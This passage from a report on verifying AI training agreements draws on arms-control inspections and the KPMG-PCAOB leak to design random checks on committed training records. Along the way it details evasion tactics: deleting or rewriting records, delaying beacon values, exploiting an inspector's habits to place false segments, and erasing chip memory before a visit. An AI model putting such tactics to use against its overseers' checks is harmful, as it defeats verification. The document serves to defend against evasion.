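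Withholding the name of the site to be inspected makes concealment much more work. Suppose a state has 40 sites, four of which hold something forbidden, and faces 15 inspections a year at sites picked at random. If it learns each target early enough to clear it, it needs an average of only 1.5 clearances a year. If it has to start clearing before it knows the target, it must clear all four sites for every inspection, or 60 clearances a year. Each clearance also risks detection by satellite or by an informant.

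The first notice can still narrow down which site will be inspected. INF teams had to enter at the airport closest to the site, and the Soviet Union had only two entry points, Moscow and Irkutsk, according to the definitions in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. If the notice named Irkutsk, Soviet officials could rule out every base in the west of the country. The notice also listed the inspectors' names, which might hint at the kind of site they planned to inspect.

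Quotas also give inspected parties advance knowledge. The START *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allows each side 15 inspections a year to check updated weapons data, with at most two at any one facility. After a base's second inspection, its staff know that no more of this kind can come until the next year. Similarly, if the total number of spot checks is fixed, a prover can count them and know when none remain.

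Aircraft are especially easy to move. Under START, if fewer than 70 percent of a base's bombers will be there in the first 20 hours of an inspection, the inspected state's escorts must tell the team before it leaves for the base. The team can then inspect the base anyway, pick another site, or go home without using up one of its inspections. If it inspects the base, the escorts must name the airfield of every absent bomber that is still in the country.

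Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member state, but that state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It has 108 hours after they land to let them in, and can spend days negotiating the boundary of the site and what they may see. This gives it five days to remove drums, equipment and papers. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording vehicles that leave the site, but about a day can pass before then with no such record.

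A day's notice does less harm when the evidence is hard to remove, and chemical traces are much harder to remove than drums. In 1997, UN inspectors found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi equipment, about six years after Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons. The IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had renovated parts of it in 2003, before the agency could take samples there.

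In elimination inspections under INF, one side watches the other destroy its missiles. The inspecting side must give 72 hours' notice and name the site from the start. This does no harm, because the inspected state wants to show that it has destroyed the missiles.

### Exits, seals, cameras and random visits

Once INF or START inspectors reach a base, they can watch its exits and check vehicles that try to leave. This works well for missiles because INF inspectors need to stop only vehicles big enough to carry treaty equipment. Exit checks would work badly for training records because a five-terabyte checkpoint fits on a pocket-sized drive.

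Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. The inspectors' own equipment needs this protection too. INF teams could leave theirs at the airport between visits, in tamper-proof containers inside a storage area that neither side could open alone.

Cameras in Iraq had mixed results, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that took over there in 1999. They helped inspectors see whether a site was preparing for a visit, and they probably deterred some violations. But dust covered the lenses, sunlight obscured the picture at certain hours, and the power supply was unreliable. Iraq also often avoided using machines that inspectors had pointed a camera at.

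The closest precedent for a spot check on training records is the short-notice random inspection that the IAEA uses at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator declares each uranium delivery and each finished product in an electronic "mailbox" that it can't edit afterward, and must then keep the items available for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random and compare a sample of the items with the declarations.

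The operator must make each declaration before it knows whether inspectors will check it, just as a prover must commit before the draw. Inspectors tried this at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina in the 1990s. Over six months, the plant made daily declarations and the IAEA carried out eight unannounced inspections, which showed that the method was practical at a large plant. The trial did not test the method against an operator who was trying to cheat.

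### Iraq's efforts to learn where inspectors were going

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA could inspect any site without notice, but UNSCOM's early teams often announced their destinations 24 hours ahead. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, reported that this gave officials a day to remove material, which they could return afterward.

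Iraq also tried to discover UNSCOM's plans. Former officials told the Survey Group that intelligence officers bugged hotel rooms, intercepted phone calls and tried to recruit inspectors, sometimes by offering them favorable treatment in future business. One former security officer said that when the Iraqi officer assigned to a UN team learned where it was going, he or she radioed the site in a prearranged code. A colleague there could then use any means to keep the team out until the site was clean.

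Much of this comes from people who had served the fallen government, some of them in detention, so individual stories are hard to confirm. *Disarming Iraq*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, makes similar claims about surveillance of inspectors in Bahrain and New York. It also says satellites showed officials taking banned items out of the back of a building while inspectors came in at the front.

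UNSCOM responded by hiding its destination for as long as possible. Tucker describes teams that took roundabout routes so their Iraqi escorts could not guess the target. On arrival, they typically ordered workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopters circled to make sure nobody removed equipment. But each team had begun its stay by explaining the purpose of its mission to Iraqi officials, which gave the officials some idea of what to hide.

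Sites that had warning of an inspection did not always remove the evidence. In July 1998, inspectors waited for more than an hour at the entrance to Iraq's air force headquarters. Once inside, they found a document on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in its war with Iran, which cast doubt on Iraq's account of how many it had destroyed. Iraqi officials then took the document from the chief inspector's hands. A senior Iraqi official blamed the discovery on the laziness of the brigadier responsible, who went to prison, and Saddam Hussein ordered a committee to purge similar records from weapons plants.

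UNMOVIC doubts that any inspection, however fast and well targeted, can stop a state from concealing or destroying papers, which are easier to hide than missiles. A training record consists entirely of files, which are easier still to copy, alter or delete, so surprise inspections alone would protect it poorly.

### Declarations that changed as inspectors learned more

Iraq also adjusted its story to what the inspectors already knew. It had to submit a "full, final and complete" account of its weapons programs, but kept submitting new ones when UNSCOM found something missing. Tucker writes that Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the UN knew and declared little else, so their declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. A prover could do much the same if it could revise its record after learning which segments the verifier would open.

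In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to boxes of weapons documents on Kamel's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi forces had moved the boxes there days earlier, after burning about a quarter of the papers. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to suggest they had been there for years.

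A dated commitment to the whole collection would have shown that a quarter of it was missing, but not whether the documents were true. UNMOVIC found that to be a separate problem, because Iraq also gave inspectors forged and misleading papers.

### Who learned UNSCOM's plans

Iraq accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence for hostile governments instead of disarming the country. UNMOVIC records the accusation without endorsing it, but says UNSCOM's close cooperation with some governments created a strong perception that UNSCOM was under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain.

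UNSCOM's dependence on governments is well documented. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them. It relied on an American U-2 spy plane for aerial photographs, and Tucker notes that it told the US government before each flight which places it wanted to photograph. A member state supplied the encryption that UNSCOM used to keep mission plans from Iraq, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that some countries could probably have read UNSCOM's messages with enough effort. This shows how a supplier could learn an inspectorate's plans, though it doesn't prove that anyone used the inspections to spy.

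Inspectors who follow intelligence tips can also never prove that they chose a site only to look for weapons. A public random draw would have answered suspicions about their motives, but it would have been a poor way to find sites that Iraq had not declared. A random draw works better for a training record because the commitment lists every segment in advance.

UNMOVIC tried to be more independent. It employed its own staff, bought commercial satellite images, and accepted intelligence from governments without giving them any in return. Between November 27, 2002, and March 18, 2003, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Only 88 of those sites were new to UN inspectors, and Iraq knew that most of the other 323 might be inspected again.

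UNSCOM's destinations were hard to keep secret because its teams shared vehicles, medics, translators and helicopters, and whoever assigned these had to know where each team was going. When teams kept their plans from each other, two sometimes turned up at the same site, or a team arrived at what it thought was a new site and found that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC put one planning division in charge of all its inspections, but had too little time in the field to find out whether this solved the problem.

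The inspectors could also give away a visit themselves. In December 2002, *How a 'leak' turned out to be an own goal* (Sengupta, 2002) described a supposedly unannounced visit to a military company south of Baghdad, whose director had known that the inspectors were coming. One UN official suggested that the Iraqis had guessed from the direction of the convoy, and a spokesman said he had no idea how they knew. The UN then admitted that it had told the Iraqis.

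At the Balad military base, by contrast, soldiers seemed surprised when another team arrived, and the inspectors stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Sengupta also reported that inspectors held confidential talks outdoors because they could not sweep their Baghdad headquarters for bugs. According to UNMOVIC's later account, staff did sweep the offices occasionally, so either the practice changed or one account is wrong.

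The Survey Group's evidence on this period is mixed. Former officials said Iraqi intelligence had stopped intercepting inspectors' communications by then because it feared the inspectors would notice. But an unnamed foreign government reported that Iraqi agents still tried to warn sites before inspectors arrived.

### The end of New START and the loss of access in Iran

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, the treaty took effect on February 5, 2011 for ten years, and the two governments later extended it for five more, so its term ended in February 2026. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019, and Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023.

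Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended the IAEA's right to visit sites at 24 hours' or two hours' notice. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the IAEA's inspectors left the country. They later returned to some undamaged sites. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants and could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

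A seal or camera is useful only if inspectors can return to check it. After a long gap, they may be unable to tell whether material is missing or when it was removed. A hash that the prover has already handed over remains valid through such a gap. If relations between two states collapsed for a year and then recovered, the verifier could still demand the segments behind an old commitment, provided the prover had kept the files.

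### A commitment as a seal on every site

The INF Treaty froze one base for a few hours after inspectors had named it. A commitment to a training record freezes every segment before anyone has picked one, so even a week's notice of which segments will be checked helps the prover only by giving it time to lose files.

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons, along with documents about them. This may have removed the weapons, but inspectors could not confirm how many there had been, and UNMOVIC blames the secret destruction for prolonging the inspections. A prover that deletes its files creates the same uncertainty, which supports counting lost records as failures.

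Waiting can even help the verifier. After laboratory methods improved, samples that inspectors had taken in Iraq in the 1990s tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain. UNMOVIC recommended keeping samples for 15 years. Committed training records could similarly be kept and checked later with better tests, as Cankaya proposes.

A commitment protects only the files it covers, not chips or buildings. An Nvidia H100 can overwrite all its working memory in a fraction of a second, so even an hour's warning would be enough to erase every trace of a forbidden run from it. A ban on moving equipment would not prevent this, because the memory can be erased without moving the chips. Shavit proposes logging snapshots at random moments to leave evidence that survives. Without such logs, even an unannounced inspector would probably be too late, since guards at the gate could delay the visit by a few minutes.

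The hardware takes longer to move, but not always much longer. The hidden run the size of GPT-3 in the earlier example used 121 chips for 30 days. Those chips would fit in 16 eight-chip servers, which one truck could carry. Inspectors could seal the racks and list the chips' serial numbers on an earlier visit, so that they would at least notice missing chips, but this doesn't help with a building they have never seen.

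| What the verifier wants to check | What the prover can do with a day's notice | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Segments it has committed to | Lose or delete them | A missing segment counts as a failure |
| Records it has not yet committed to | Rewrite them | An earlier deadline for the commitment |
| The memory of its chips | Erase it | Logs that the prover cannot alter |
| The chips | Move some of them | Seals, lists of serial numbers and guarded exits |
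| Network cables and taps | Reconnect or bypass them | Seals, cameras and regular checks |

An agreement could allow days of notice for checks on segments of the training record that the prover has already committed to, but much less for visits to buildings. Before a data center visit, the verifier could announce only that inspectors were coming to the country. After they landed, it could name the building and require the prover to stop moving equipment and preserve its logs immediately. The random draw that picks the building must stay secret until the building is named, but a draw that picks committed segments can be published right away.

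## Leaks of the draw, and how to guard against them

A single leak of the draw before the prover commits can defeat the check, even if the mathematics is sound. For example, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the audits of American public companies, leaked inspection lists to the accounting firm KPMG between 2015 and 2017.

The PCAOB keeps its choice of audits to inspect secret until shortly before each inspection. According to the Department of Justice, this is to stop auditors from changing their working papers in anticipation. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought along that year's list of audits to be inspected. *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says that KPMG had already locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and nobody appears to have changed them.

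In March 2016 another PCAOB employee phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out 13 names. This time the papers were still open, because KPMG allowed 45 days after each audit report to assemble the final file. Its staff went through the papers of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. That year's inspection results contained no criticism of how KPMG audited banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years. The PCAOB also praised the quality of two of the reviewed audits.

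The first leak did less harm because KPMG had already locked most of the papers. The firm now locks them within two business days of the audit report. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a penalty that also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that courts later threw out several people's criminal convictions. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the government conceded it had not shown the leaked information to be "property", a point central to its fraud case.

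### People who know the list

The risk grows with the number of people who see the list before the commitment. If each of 20 officials has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent, and the prover's escape probability in the standing example rises from 4.7 to 22 percent. With three officials, the escape probability rises only to 7.5 percent.

Iraqi intelligence tried to recruit UN inspectors, and KPMG hired PCAOB staff. A verifier can bar its inspectors from working for the inspected side for some years after they leave, and log everyone who opens a list. These measures matter most for choices that have to stay secret for a while, such as which building to visit. For committed segments, the verifier can avoid the problem by drawing the list only after the commitment arrives.

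### Seeds that exist before the commitment

The main safeguard is to create the random number only after receiving the commitment, so that the number can't leak beforehand. A spy who learns it even a minute after it is created is too late to help the prover rewrite its record.

| Design | When the random number comes into existence | What someone could steal before the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| *OVIG*, with a later block hash or beacon value | After the provider has posted its commitments | Nothing held by the verifier |
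| Cankaya's network taps | Whenever the verifier decides to issue a challenge | Nothing, if the verifier creates the number at that point |
| Basic protocol of Zhao and colleagues | Not specified, although the verifier draws the list after the hashes arrive | The verifier's secret, if it is an old one |
| Verifier commits to a seed before a 100-day run | Before the run | The seed, for 100 days |
| Verifier registers a key for a verifiable random function before the run | The key exists throughout, and the output follows from it | The key, which lets the prover grind |

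*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another design for monitoring data centers, also records commitments before it challenges randomly selected outputs.

A public beacon may depend on an old secret, as drand depends on its group's private key. A state that worries about this can combine the drand value with dice rolled after the commitment.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centers contains a stock of random numbers that would be unsuitable for the draw. The prover's and verifier's devices generate these numbers together in bulk and use them to overwrite parts of network messages that could carry hidden signals. Generating them in advance avoids slowing the traffic, but the prover's device then holds them before they are used. If the verifier took its seed from this stock, the prover would have the list of records to be checked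 in advance.

### The machine that computes the list

The rule for turning a seed into a list is public, so the machine that applies it doesn't need to hold any secrets. But the draw can leak if staff load the real seed early, for instance to test the software. They should test with a dummy seed and enter the real one only after the commitment has arrived.

An intruder could also make the machine produce a false list that leaves out certain segments. If the seed is public, both sides can compute the list on their own equipment and compare. A verifier that draws in private can use two offline computers from different suppliers, and can roll dice instead of relying on an electronic generator that someone may have sabotaged.

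### Delayed and blocked beacon values

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) lists among its threats a prover that drops, delays or forges commitments on their way to the verifier. A state that controls its own network can also interfere with incoming messages, including beacon values meant for inspectors on its territory.

The state can withhold a value, but it can't substitute one of its own, because it can't forge the beacon's signature. An old drand value would fail too, because its signature belongs to a different round. The inspectors must bring the beacon's public key with them, since a state that supplied a false key could also supply false values that pass verification.

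Delaying a beacon value helps the state only if the rules let the prover commit after the value is due. Suppose the value is due at 12:20, and the prover may commit until the inspectors have seen it. The state reads the value at 12:20 and blocks the inspectors from seeing it until 12:50. In that half hour, the prover can properly train the two 14-minute segments the value selects and invent entries for many others.

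A time-stamping server outside the state's network, perhaps in a third country, can prevent this by issuing an independent receipt for each commitment. Under the agreement, only commitments with a receipt from before 12:20 count, so the state gains nothing by blocking the beacon value. If the server also records that value, the prover can't claim that it never appeared.

Messages about visits to buildings need more protection, because they must stay secret until the inspectors name the site. Encryption hides the text, but a sudden burst of messages can still reveal that a visit is coming. The verifier can guard against this by sending messages of the same length at fixed times, whether or not it has anything to report.

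### Patterns in past choices

A prover may be able to predict the list without a leak. In 2015 KPMG hired an outside consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect the following year. The official KPMG had recruited then gave the consultant confidential information about how the board chose audits.

Habits are risky even if nobody leaks the selection rule, because a developer could infer them from past checks. Suppose an inspector picks segments by hand and always avoids the first 100 of a 10,000-segment run, because little seems to happen there. With 300 checks per run, a fair draw would miss any particular block of 100 segments 4.7 percent of the time. The chance of missing that block in three runs in a row is about 1 in 10,000. Each run has 100 such blocks, and the chance that fair draws would miss at least one of them in all three runs is about 1 percent.

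If a prover finds an untouched block after three checks, it can therefore be fairly sure that the inspector avoids that block, and can put 100 false segments there. A uniform draw prevents this, as long as the verifier doesn't adjust lists that look uneven. The verifier can also run the same test on its own past lists.

### Challenging old commitments again

If a list leaks, the verifier can later draw a new one from the same commitment. Cankaya's design allows this for as long as the verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the records. A prover that prepared only the segments on the first list can't go back and repair the others.

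Let q be the chance that the first list leaked, and ε₁ and ε₂ the ordinary escape probabilities for the two draws. If the second random number didn't exist when the prover committed, the prover escapes both checks with probability

(q + (1 − q)ε₁) × ε₂

In the running example with q = 5 percent, two draws of 300 segments reduce the escape probability to 0.4 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for a single draw of 600. Even splitting the original 300 checks into two draws of 150 lowers the escape probability from 9.4 to 5.6 percent.

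The second draw should use a different source, because anyone who stole drand's signing key before the prover committed could predict later drand values as easily as the first. The disadvantage of a later check is that the developer may have been using a forbidden model for a year by the time the verifier finds the false record.

The prover has to store much more than the verifier. If each of the 10,000 checkpoints takes up five terabytes, a full set takes up 50 petabytes. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives for one copy would cost about €900,000. The verifier needs to keep only the Merkle root and proof of when it arrived.

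If its training is exactly reproducible, the prover could store only every tenth checkpoint and regenerate the rest. That would save about €800,000 on drives, but answering a challenge of 300 segments would occupy the original cluster for about 15 days. Storing everything is probably cheaper.

The verifier's share is larger when the taps hash network traffic instead. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the verifier's hashes would take up to 200 petabytes for the 100,000-chip data center whose traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes a year. At the same price, the drives for these hashes would cost about €3.6 million, though hashing larger groups of packets would greatly reduce this.

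In both cases, the simplest arrangement is for each state to pay for its own storage. Two states with similar amounts of computing would then have similar costs. If one wanted the other to keep records longer than the agreed period, it could offer to pay for the extra years.

### Looking for signs of foreknowledge

After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks to replace the ones KPMG had known about. It found problems with the auditing of loan-loss reserves at six of them. Suppose the leak had made no difference and the six poor audits were scattered at random among these ten banks and the seven KPMG had reviewed. The chance of all six falling among the replacements would then be 1.7 percent. The comparison is rough, because the PCAOB doesn't pick audits at random and knew about the leak when it inspected the replacements.

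A verifier can routinely check for leaks by having two teams draw segments from the same runs. One team draws most of the segments, and the other draws a small control set using its own source of randomness. The verifier then re-runs both sets in the same way. If the prover has advance knowledge of only the first team's list, the control set should fail at a higher rate.

Suppose ordinary faults cause one segment in 1,000 to fail, and the prover has also falsified one segment in 100 and kept the falsified segments off the routine list. About three segments fail in 3,000 routine checks. About three also fail in 300 control checks, a rate of about 1.1 percent.

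If neither list had leaked, each failure would have had a 1 in 11 chance (300 in 3,300) of falling in the control set. The probability that at least three of the six failures would fall there is 1.2 percent. For at least four of seven failures, it is 0.2 percent.

The next table assumes three failures in 3,000 routine checks. It shows the smallest number of control failures that would occur by chance no more than 1 percent of the time, and how likely the verifier is to see at least that many if the prover is cheating as described.

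| Control checks | Control failures needed | Chance of seeing that many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 4% |
| 100 | 2 | 30% |
| 300 | 4 | 42% |
| 600 | 5 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 96% |

A control set of 30 is therefore almost useless. A reliable test takes between 600 and 1,000 checks, so a verifier that re-runs only a few hundred segments a year would have to combine several years of results.

The verifier can prove a violation without this comparison if it can show that a single segment is false. But the comparison can reveal that the routine list has been leaking, which would be a reason to challenge old commitments again. It can also help when the prover blames every failure on lost files or faulty equipment.

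If the prover knows both lists in advance, both sets will pass, and no number of checks drawn from those lists can distinguish this prover from one that always complies.

The verifier then has to rely on other evidence, such as reports from insiders. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Insiders stopped the KPMG scheme in 2017, after the firm had obtained that year's list. A KPMG partner who had been warned that the PCAOB would inspect her audit suspected a leak. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone could change the papers.
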